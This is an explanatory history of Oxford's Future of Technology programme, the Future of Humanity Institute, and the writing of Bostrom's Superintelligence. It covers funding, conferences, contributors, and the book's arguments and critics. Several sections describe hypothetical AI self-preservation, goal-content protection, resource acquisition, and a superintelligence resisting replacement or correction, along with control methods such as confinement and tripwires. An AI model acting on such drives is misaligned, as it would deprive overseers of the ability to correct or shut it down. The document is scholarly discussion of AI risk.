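# The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and the making of Superintelligence

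## What was the programme, and how did AI come to dominate its work on existential risk?

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was a research programme that ran at Oxford University from 2011 until 2014 or 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and had also run another Oxford group, the Future of Humanity Institute, since 2005. During the programme, Bostrom finished *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a book about what might happen if machines came to out-think humans. It became a New York Times bestseller and brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide public.

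A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Bostrom (2009), writing before the programme began, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. A war that killed billions but left survivors who could rebuild would not meet this definition.

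### The School, the institute and the programme

All three bodies owed their start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote more than a hundred books and turned to forecasting. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) recounts that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. The money endowed the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. A small part went to Bostrom's institute, enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom told Ough that the institute was at first "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions.

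The programme came six years later, as a second large grant from the School. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) reports that the School gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The programme then brought in £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The report is an insider's account, as Anders Sandberg worked at the institute from 2006 until it closed in April 2024.

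Sources disagree about when the programme ended. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as its director from 2011 to 2014, which fits Sandberg's dates for the funding. The Oxford Martin School's retrospective web page, *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, gives 2015 as the end of the grant. The research money may have run out a little before the School closed the account, but none of the three sources explains the gap.

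Sandberg counts the programme's grant as part of the institute's income and calls the programme one of the institute's projects. By that count, the School supplied about 60 per cent of what the institute received between 2005 and 2016. The School presents the programme as its own and lists Bostrom's book among the results. The two accounts are compatible, because the same people did the work, but they make it hard to credit any one result to the programme alone.

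### What the programme was for

The Oxford Martin School describes the programme's aim as predicting the course of transformative technologies thirty to fifty years ahead and working out how society should prepare for them. It gives machine superintelligence as an example of a technology for detailed study, while human enhancement, synthetic biology and biosecurity, and surveillance technology were to get broader analysis. AI therefore had a privileged place from the start, but as a research subject with benefits as well as risks, and nothing in the programme's remit made it the chief danger to humanity.

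The programme's publications were more varied than the fame of *Superintelligence* suggests. Of the thirteen the School lists, seven are about economics, covering jobs, cities, patents, brands and the financing of innovation. Two, Bostrom's book and a paper on famous AI predictions, are mainly about AI. The rest include a book on nanotechnology by the engineer Eric Drexler and a paper on constructor theory, a proposal in fundamental physics. The list is presumably a selection, and counting titles gives a patent paper the same weight as a bestseller, but the range of subjects shows that the group had not devoted itself entirely to AI risk.

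The programme's other widely cited work, which the School describes before *Superintelligence*, was *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study of automation by the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of 702 American occupations by hand as automatable or not, and trained a statistical classifier on those labels. Its inputs were official ratings of how much each job requires dexterity, creativity and social skill, which Frey and Osborne took to be the main bottlenecks for machines. The classifier then gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation, and about 47 per cent of American employment fell in the high-probability group.

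Sandberg calls that figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". It measures how many people worked in occupations that technology might become able to take over, perhaps within a decade or two. It does not forecast unemployment, because it leaves out whether employers would find automation worth paying for and what new work might appear. The study is about AI in a broad sense but has no bearing on extinction. It led to a separate programme at the School on technology and employment, later renamed for the future of work. AI came to dominate the group's work on existential risk, but the programme also did a good deal of other work.

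### How one chapter became the book

The Future of Humanity Institute also began with a broader agenda than AI. Its founding web page listed four research programmes: global catastrophic risks, maximizing human potential, the ethics of human enhancement, and the impacts of future technologies. AI appeared under the last, as one example alongside molecular manufacturing. The institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of enhancement. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

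Bostrom's own interest was much older. His first paper on superintelligence dates from the 1990s, when he belonged to the transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of human biology. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), quotes the paper's prediction that if nobody could guarantee that such machines were harmless, "they will probably be created nevertheless". Sandberg recalls that AI was "one of the risks that most concerned us" at the institute for years before it became a core part of the academic research.

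AI came to dominate through a book that Bostrom began in 2009 as a general survey of existential risks. In Sandberg's account, Bostrom soon found the chapter on AI "getting out of hand". Khatchadourian adds that Bostrom had also sketched chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but that many of those problems came to seem less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing. Eventually Bostrom pasted it into a new file. He gave the same account in Andersen's *Omens* (2013), an essay in the magazine Aeon, saying that he moved the AI pages to a separate file and "began there instead".

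The sources do not quite agree on when Bostrom began *Superintelligence*. Andersen describes him assembling notes "early last year", which would mean early 2012, since the Future of Humanity Institute's *Appearances* (2013) puts the interview in February 2013. Ough, who interviewed Bostrom for his 2025 book, also sets the story in the early 2010s. But according to Sandberg, an early manuscript was already circulating at an institute conference in January 2011, so the work must have started before 2012. Khatchadourian's chronology supports 2009, because he describes Bostrom struggling with the general book when AI researchers met at Asilomar, California, that February.

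If a draft about superintelligence existed by January 2011, Bostrom had settled on AI before the programme's money arrived. The School's grant probably paid for much of the writing and research, but it did not cause the turn to AI.

Sandberg gives two reasons why AI came to dominate. Work on enhancement was winding down by 2010 because its likely impact over the coming years looked minor next to AI and global catastrophe. The risks from superintelligent systems also turned out to be "much deeper and wider than initially expected". This second reason is about how much there was to find out. A subject can fill a book because nobody has worked on it, even if it isn't the most likely way for humanity to end, so a claim about relative danger needs a separate argument.

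### Where AI comes first

Bostrom's best-known paper of the period does not supply that argument. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), which the School lists among the programme's publications, makes the case for reducing existential risk in general. It proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The reasoning rests on the size of what would be lost. Khatchadourian reports the arithmetic. Give a one per cent chance to a future full of flourishing digital minds, and lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. If N is the number of lives in that future, the claim is that

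0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ × N = 10²⁰,

which requires N to be about 10⁴². (Khatchadourian mentions "trillions" of minds, which would be far too few.) Anyone who doubts that such tiny probabilities should steer decisions will resist the conclusion, but even someone who accepts it has learned only that existential risks matter enormously. The sum comes out the same for an asteroid as for an AI.

According to the paper, most of the biggest risks seem to come from future technology. Bostrom was telling journalists the same thing. The Long Now Foundation's *How long is humanity's future* quotes Andersen describing the risks that keep Bostrom awake as those with "no human track record of survival". Humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and eruptions, which is some evidence that it can survive another century of them. No such record exists for a technology that nobody has built. Quartz's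 *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* reports that Bostrom told Andersen that even a supervolcano that set humanity back 100,000 years would be "a brief pause on cosmic time scales".

*Omens* names AI as the one such technology that Bostrom "has been thinking about a lot lately". Other outlets then ranked it above other threats. According to io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, the institute's thinkers consider AI far deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. Bostrom came close to saying so himself in *Superintelligence*. In the preface he describes superintelligence as quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced, and near the end he calls steering AI towards a good outcome the "essential task of our age".

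### The argument and its critics

The case for putting AI first has four main premises: a superintelligence would be extremely powerful, it would not necessarily share our goals, there may be only one chance to get it right, and success would help with the other risks. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a sympathetic review of *Superintelligence*, is a useful guide to how these premises were received at the time and collects several sceptics' objections.

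**Power.** Bostrom likes to compare people with gorillas: a modest advantage in intelligence left one primate in charge of the planet and the other close to extinction. Digital minds would have further advantages, since their owners could copy them, edit them, and add memory and processing speed. To describe how quickly a machine might pull ahead, Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

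rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human developers. After a "crossover point", most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If it rises faster than intelligence, progress slows.

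Most of the technical disagreement is about one of the two terms in this ratio. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that recalcitrance might climb steeply, because exponentially growing complexity could be "a kind of wall" for machines and humans alike. Computers might then stop improving at about human intelligence, though with quicker access to knowledge. The book's list of digital advantages is a partial answer, since a million fast copies of one able researcher could be formidable even if no copy were a genius, but the copies would run into the same wall.

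Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, questioned the numerator. Using funding to measure effort, she looked for evidence that more effort on a technology makes it improve faster, and found surprisingly little. This is awkward for Bostrom, although funding is only a rough measure of what he has in mind. Doubling a field's budget is different from making all its researchers cleverer, which has few historical precedents.

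The economist Robin Hanson, himself a research associate of the institute, made a more fundamental objection. He takes "intelligence" to be a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He also argues that innovation is spread over the whole economy, and that no single project should be able to outrun the rest of the world. Bostrom replies that the outcome depends on timing. If the leading project is months ahead of its rivals and the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before anyone can catch up; if the takeoff lasts decades, Hanson is probably right. Bostrom grants that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded" and asks only that people take the faster ones seriously. In Brundage's judgement the book "hardly settles the issue", and settling it would require an account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved,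 which AI researchers did not have.

Bostrom claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that many different goals give a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A machine as clever as Einstein could care only about counting blades of grass. The obvious objection is that people will choose the machine's goals. Brundage notes in passing that designers control an artefact's motivations in a way that evolution never did. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had said decades earlier that he was not convinced it would be difficult to keep a computer's goals in tune with human ones.

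Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would do what its makers asked for, which may be very different from what they wanted. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the institute, gave the example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brundage found this part of the book persuasive. It is a strong argument that goals are hard to specify, but it does not show that engineers would fail to notice a badly specified goal in time. Bostrom needs the next premise to show that.

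In the preface, Bostrom argues that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. People could not make it safe in the usual way, by letting the technology fail and then fixing it. But this argument depends heavily on the premise that one project gets far ahead of the rest. If Hanson is right that none will, there would be many systems of similar ability, and their makers could correct mistakes in one with the help of the others. Even if Bostrom and Hanson agreed about goals, they could disagree on this point solely because they expect takeoff to happen at different speeds.

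Many AI researchers in those years did not engage with the premises and objected that the matter was too remote. One said in Khatchadourian's article that it was no more worth worrying about than overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Bart Selman, who co-organized the Asilomar meeting, remembered the mood there as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, was less comfortable and would not say that people were 99 per cent certain to be safe for fifty years. Brundage replies that the sceptics misunderstood Bostrom's claim. Bostrom accepted that human-level machines might be decades away but argued that the control problem could take decades too, so the failings of AI in 2015 did little to refute him.

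A superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and guard against asteroids, engineered plagues and dangerous nanotechnology, but a world that had dealt with nanotechnology would still face superintelligence. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters to Bostrom. He proposes a principle of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

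Brundage agreed with the principle but complained that the book gives little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. The principle also contains an argument for haste, because if a good superintelligence would remove the other dangers, every year of delay leaves humanity exposed to them. Bostrom therefore has to argue that the extra safety is worth the wait. To Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer at Microsoft, an invention that will either end the world or save it looked like religion, "people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition". His objection is about motives and doesn't address the premises. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres, makes a related historical point, tracing the first wave of existential risk studies to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook. People who hoped for superintelligence were more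 likely than others to think hard about how it could go wrong, and perhaps to rate its importance highly.

Even a reader who accepts all four premises must still compare AI with the other leading risks before ranking it first. Natural hazards are easy to set aside because humanity has survived them for so long. Engineered pandemics are harder to set aside because, like AI, they are new and man-made, and the chapter that would have assessed them was among those Bostrom left in the old file. Brundage stops short of the ranking. He accepts that an intelligence explosion is worth strong consideration and research now, "if not necessarily the 'essential task of our age'".

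## Who discussed and corrected the drafts?

Bostrom spent more than three years trying out the argument of *Superintelligence* on others, including colleagues who met to discuss the work in progress, guests at conferences in Oxford, and researchers in California who commented on the manuscript. As far as the evidence shows, very few of them owed their jobs to the Oxford Martin programme.

### The study group and the whiteboard room

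While Bostrom was writing, a study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with ability across the whole range of human thinking, met at the Future of Humanity Institute and discussed the book. Sandberg says in one account that the group discussed Bostrom's draft and produced parallel papers, and in a slightly different account that its research "led to" the book. The first account fits the dates better, because a manuscript existed by January 2011, and the institute hired its two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong's hiring date is weaker evidence, since he had already written a technical report for the institute in 2010.

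The institute rented part of Littlegate House, an office block with few windows. Around 2011 it moved downstairs to a bigger set of rooms, where Sandberg insisted on more whiteboards. The whiteboards encircled a central space, officially the James Martin Room, which the staff called the "whiteboard panopticon". According to Ough, researchers there sketched the likely course of an interstellar war and possible solutions to AI safety, a problem one of them briefly believed he had solved. Notes that several people had worked on could stay up for weeks. This account illustrates how the group talked, but no source links a particular passage of the book to the room.

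Six of the people Bostrom later thanked for discussions that had helped with the book were at a seminar in May 2012, although its subject was much wider than AI. Bostrom, the engineer Eric Drexler and the physicist David Deutsch discussed how to analyse the limits of technological progress. Sandberg's photograph shows Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord at the table, and the philosopher Vincent Müller was just out of the frame.

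### The conferences

The earliest known readers outside the institute were guests at its Winter Intelligence conference on 14–17 January 2011. The institute ran this conference itself, so the book had outside readers before the programme's money arrived.

The Future of Humanity Institute held a Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. Sandberg calls it the institute's first conference explicitly about AI, though the notice on its website, *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, also listed sessions on consciousness and collective intelligence. According to the organisers' report, quoted on the LessWrong page *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Matthew Blaschko and Ben Kuipers described the state of the art in machine perception and learning. Moshe Looks of Google suggested that enormous data sets might produce a statistical "intelligence" very unlike the traditional idea of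 AI, which is roughly how language models later developed. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, discussed the foresight needed to make AI safe. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also spoke.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 questionnaires and a response rate of about 41 per cent, which suggests that about 85 people attended. Sixteen of the 35 respondents worked in computing, AI or robotics and six in philosophy, so the draft went to a fairly technical audience. It is unknown how many of them read it or what they objected to.

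In December 2012 Bostrom spoke to researchers who were trying to build general AI at AGI-12, the fifth conference in an annual series, which the institute hosted at St Anne's College. The schedule in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* lists an opening by Ben Goertzel and keynotes by Margaret Boden, David Hanson, Angelo Cangelosi and Bostrom. Bostrom's keynote was called "The Superintelligence Control Problem", and chapter 9 of the book is called "The control problem".

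A companion conference, AGI-Impacts, took up the last two days. The programme's role is clearest here because, according to PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, the institute organised the conference "through" the programme. Müller (2014) writes in his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that he and Bostrom ran the academic side with support from Armstrong, Ord and Sandberg. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator, handled the practical side with help from Dewey and others. Most of the roughly 150 AGI-12 participants also attended AGI-Impacts. The reviewers accepted 11 of 39 papers. The submissions focused so heavily on danger that Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue that followed.

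The keynote speakers were Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Steve Omohundro, who argued that a machine built only to win at chess could have reason to break into computers and rob banks. The book has a section on this kind of reasoning, "Instrumental convergence", but Bostrom had published a paper on it earlier that year, so the argument was probably discussed at the conference but didn't originate there. Müller observed that none of the authors in the journal issue used the word "singularity" for the future of AI. Bostrom also drops the word, in his first chapter, because of its techno-utopian associations.

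Müller held his Philosophy and Theory of AI conference at St Antony's College on 21–22 September 2013, two years after the first one in Thessaloniki. The conference website, PT-AI, lists eight invited speakers. Bostrom thanks three of them in the book, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists Müller as presenting the poll of experts that he and Bostrom had conducted, which went into the book's opening chapter. Otherwise the meeting came too late to change much. The book's Library of Congress control number begins with 2013, so the publisher was probably registering it within about three months of the conference.

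Brundage had given papers at both AGI-Impacts and Philosophy and Theory of AI, so he already belonged to the circle of researchers around the book when he reviewed it.

### Whom Bostrom thanks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) thanks 60 people for extensive discussions, 11 for especially detailed comments, 6 for advice or research help with parts of the book, and 11 for help in preparing the manuscript. Some are thanked more than once, so the total is 76 people. Only Dewey and Sandberg are thanked for all of the first three kinds of help. The table lists the main contributors. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

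| Person | What Bostrom thanks them for | Position during the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Discussions, detailed comments, advice or research help | Institute, from 2012 |
| Anders Sandberg | Discussions, detailed comments, advice or research help | Institute, from 2006 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Discussions, advice or research help | Institute, from 2011 |
| Eric Drexler | Discussions, advice or research help | Institute, from 2011; his 2013 book is on the programme's list |
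| Toby Ord | Discussions, detailed comments | Institute |
| Carl Shulman | Discussions, detailed comments | Formerly a MIRI researcher; Bostrom's co-author |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Detailed comments | Director of MIRI |
| Vincent Müller | Discussions | Joined the institute because of the programme |
| Carl Frey | Discussions | Programme |
| Michael Osborne | Not named | Co-author of the programme's study of jobs |
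| Robin Hanson | Discussions | Economist in the United States; institute associate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Discussions | MIRI |
| Paul Christiano | Discussions | Graduate student at Berkeley |

Academic affiliations do little to separate the programme from the institute. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom both give the institute and the Oxford Martin School as their addresses. The title page of *Superintelligence* describes Bostrom as director of the institute and a professor at the School, and does not mention the programme. The School also funded the institute directly until 2012, so its name on a paper could refer to that grant or to the programme's. The evidence of a link to the programme is strongest for Müller, who, according to Sandberg, joined because of it, and for Frey and Osborne, who wrote its study of automation.

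None of these three is among the people who commented in detail or helped with research. Bostrom thanks Frey and Müller only for discussions, along with Ian Goldin, the School's director, and James Martin, its founder. Drexler is the main exception among the programme's members, if the School's publication list is enough to count him as one. Dewey may be another, because he arrived in the year the programme received its money, but there is no evidence of which grant paid him.

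Most of the eleven people who gave detailed criticism weren't on the institute's staff either. Dewey, Ord and Sandberg worked there, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković was an associate. Evans was at least a visitor and later joined. The others included Shanahan from Imperial College London, Muehlhauser and Shulman from the MIRI circle, and Keith Mansfield, the book's editor at Oxford University Press.

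### What they contributed

Bostrom does not say who corrected what, so the next best evidence is each person's expertise. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had written a roadmap with Bostrom for copying a brain into software, which the book describes as one route to superintelligence. Dewey had a paper, "Learning What to Value", on the programme of the 2011 AGI Conference, before the institute hired him, and the book has a long section on value learning. Armstrong's research at the institute centred on formal decision theory and AI, according to a biography by the Future of Life Institute. Shulman wrote with Bostrom about selecting embryos for intelligence, and with Bostrom and Armstrong about races between AI projects, and the book discusses both subjects.

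Ord and Drexler are harder to match to chapters. Ough remembers that Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, "would relentlessly quantify", while Drexler began from a blueprint, as an engineer would.

Müller mostly organised conferences and conducted the poll, but he also had doubts about the subject. In his editorial, written while the book was in press, he pointed out that most proposals for controlling a superintelligence assume it will be an agent with goals, "rather like us", when it might have none. He worried that work on something so little understood could look like theology. Drexler made a related criticism at length in 2019, arguing that AI could come as a range of services with little need for a single goal-directed system. Bostrom does discuss "tool-AIs", meant to work as ordinary software without goals, in chapter 10. Either man could have raised the point with him during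 the writing, though neither is on record as having done so.

MIRI helped with the book's argument and production. Muehlhauser commented in detail and wrote an article with Bostrom on why AI needs to be made friendly. His colleagues Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer helped prepare the manuscript. Yudkowsky had known Bostrom since the 1990s through an online transhumanist group, and had written a paper with him on the ethics of AI. Bostrom thanks him only for discussions, in a list of sixty names, but a large part of chapter 13 is about Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

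Hanson's help is also easier to see in the book's text than in its acknowledgements. On the second page, Bostrom uses Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 in farming societies and 6.3 in industrial ones. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 and then by about 144. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives sixteen days, so Bostrom suggests that another such jump would mean an economy doubling roughly every two weeks. He says he doesn't put much weight on the pattern.

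Christiano later became known for training AI on human feedback. Ough's book says Christiano spent a period at the institute, but *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the same chapter, mentions only Christiano's collaborator Jan Leike at that point in the text. It seems safest to count Christiano as an outsider while Bostrom was writing.

### Reading the acknowledgements

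Being on the list is good evidence that someone talked to Bostrom, but weak evidence of anything more. The names are in alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show how much each person talked with him. It includes researchers, donors such as Martin and Alexander Tamas, and Ross Andersen, the journalist who interviewed Bostrom for *Omens*. The people thanked didn't necessarily agree with Bostrom, as Hanson's case shows. Omohundro is missing, although he gave a keynote on a subject that the book discusses for several pages. Bostrom admits that "the influences are too many to fully document" and apologises to anyone he has forgotten.

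The list also affects how much weight to give the book's reception. Khatchadourian names the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer among those who thought the book important, and quotes Elon Musk's praise on Twitter. Bostrom thanks all three for discussions, and he had lodged in Parfit's house. Their praise may well have been sincere, but they were already familiar with the argument.

### Was the book original?

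Khatchadourian judged in 2015 that *Superintelligence* was "not intended as a treatise of deep originality". He thought Bostrom's achievement was to bring the discipline of analytic philosophy to a mess of ideas from the margins of academic life. The publisher's blurb had called the book "profoundly ambitious and original". Brundage called it "a seminal contribution" to several fields, which is compatible with either view, since a book can found a field by organising existing ideas. Yudkowsky, who had more reason than most to notice borrowed ideas, and his co-writers describe it in *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence* as an "introduction to the basics of AI alignment theory", which is closer to Khatchadourian's view than to the blurb.

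In the chapter on control, Bostrom divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it wants. The first group includes confinement, incentives, deliberately stunting its abilities, and tripwires that shut it down. The second includes giving it explicit rules, giving it modest aims, having it work out the right values for itself, and starting from a mind whose motives are already good. Several of these ideas had been around for years, but setting them side by side was itself a contribution, because it lets readers compare which would still work against a machine cleverer than its makers.

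Bostrom had in effect already answered Khatchadourian in the book's acknowledgements, where he writes that the membrane around the writing was "fairly permeable" and that ideas had gone out through it as well as in. By 2014 the study group had published papers, Bostrom had lectured on the control problem to a hall of AGI researchers, and an early manuscript had been circulating for more than three years. So some of what looked like existing material when the book appeared had come from the work on the book itself.

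## Which of the group's papers and models went into the book?

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, on what a superintelligence would want, largely reworks Bostrom's journal article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Three other papers overlap with boxes in the book, which Bostrom used for technical material. Box 3 contains an estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution, from Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Box 10 adapts a formula from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), and Box 13 has the same model of a race between AI projects as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

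The table also includes the institute's roadmap for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which was written outside Oxford. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* follows up Bostrom's article. "The Unilateralist's Curse" is about what happens when any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone. The book's bibliography does not include the last two works, "Thinking Inside the Box", on AI that only answers questions, and Frey and Osborne's study of jobs, though the book discusses both subjects.

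| Work | Year | Affiliation | Closest part of the book | In the bibliography? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, brain emulation roadmap | 2008 | Institute | Chapter 2 | Yes |
| Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" | 2008 | Outside | Chapter 7 | Yes |
| Dewey, *Learning What to Value* | 2011 | Outside; Dewey joined the institute in 2012 | Chapter 12, Box 10 | Yes |
| Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | 2012 | Institute and School | Chapter 7 | Yes |
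| Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* | 2012 | MIRI (Shulman), institute (Bostrom) | Chapter 2, Box 3 | Yes |
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box" | 2012 | Institute | Chapter 10, on oracles | No |
| Armstrong, *General Purpose Intelligence* | 2013 | Institute and School | Chapter 7 | Yes |
| Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, "The Unilateralist's Curse" | 2013 | Institute; on the programme's list | Chapter 13 | Yes |
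| Frey and Osborne, "The Future of Employment" | 2013 | Programme | Chapter 11, on wages | No |
| Armstrong and colleagues, *Racing to the Precipice* | 2013 | Institute report | Chapter 14, Box 13 | No, but an endnote thanks Shulman and Armstrong |

### What a superintelligence would want

*The Superintelligent Will* came out in May 2012, in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* that Müller edited. Its section on instrumental convergence has five headings: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* uses the same five headings in the same order.

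Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent with almost any level of intelligence could therefore, in principle, have almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

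By "intelligence", Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is narrower than what many philosophers mean by rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom gives a similar answer to people who think a fully rational being would see moral truths and act on them. A machine could plan superbly and lack whatever faculty grasps those truths. They can still disagree about whether a machine could plan at a superhuman level without moral understanding.

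Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis covers only which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom adds that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. The danger depends heavily on this claim, which the thesis doesn't establish. Armstrong later defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physical machines.

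The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would improve an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an AI uses. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using the resources has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop checking.

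These tendencies have exceptions too. An agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from change, since a future self with other goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. But it might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises if doing so persuaded others to trust it. More intelligence does not always justify the resources it requires. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. The case for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a single superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom admits that competition between several powerful agents complicates this case in ways he does not fully understand. This argument, too, is therefore weaker if Hanson is right that no project will get far ahead.

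Most of the idea of instrumental convergence came from Omohundro. "The Basic AI Drives", presented at the first AGI conference in 2008, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, preserve their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom calls Omohundro's work "pioneering" and says the underlying idea is the same as his, but he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom added qualifications and combined the idea with the orthogonality thesis. If both are right, a harmless-sounding goal gives little assurance that an AI will behave harmlessly.

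### Repeating evolution

Several writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is not extremely hard. In the second, engineers could run an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer until intelligence appeared. Box 3, "What would it take to recapitulate evolution?", is about how much computing power that would take.

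Shulman and Bostrom count neurons, because testing each candidate mind would probably mean simulating its brain. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. Giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, makes 10²⁴, and they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. They then suppose that a computer must get through a billion years of evolution in one year:

computing speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × operations per second for each neuron.

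The last number depends on how much detail a simulation needs. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models can take up to 10,000 times that many, while models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only a thousandth as many as the simple model.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper bound follows from their figures, but the least demanding model they describe gives about 10³⁴, a thousand times their lower bound, and they don't explain the difference. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so another century at that rate would multiply their speed by about 10¹⁵. A machine that started at 10¹⁶ would then only just reach the lower bound.

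But engineers could be much less wasteful than nature. They could select directly for intelligence, skip the long contest between immune systems and parasites, and avoid reliably lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Saving 25 would bring even the highest estimate down to 10¹⁹, whereas saving five would leave it far out of reach. The calculation therefore rules out simply copying evolution for a long time, but it gives little indication of how soon a more efficient search could succeed.

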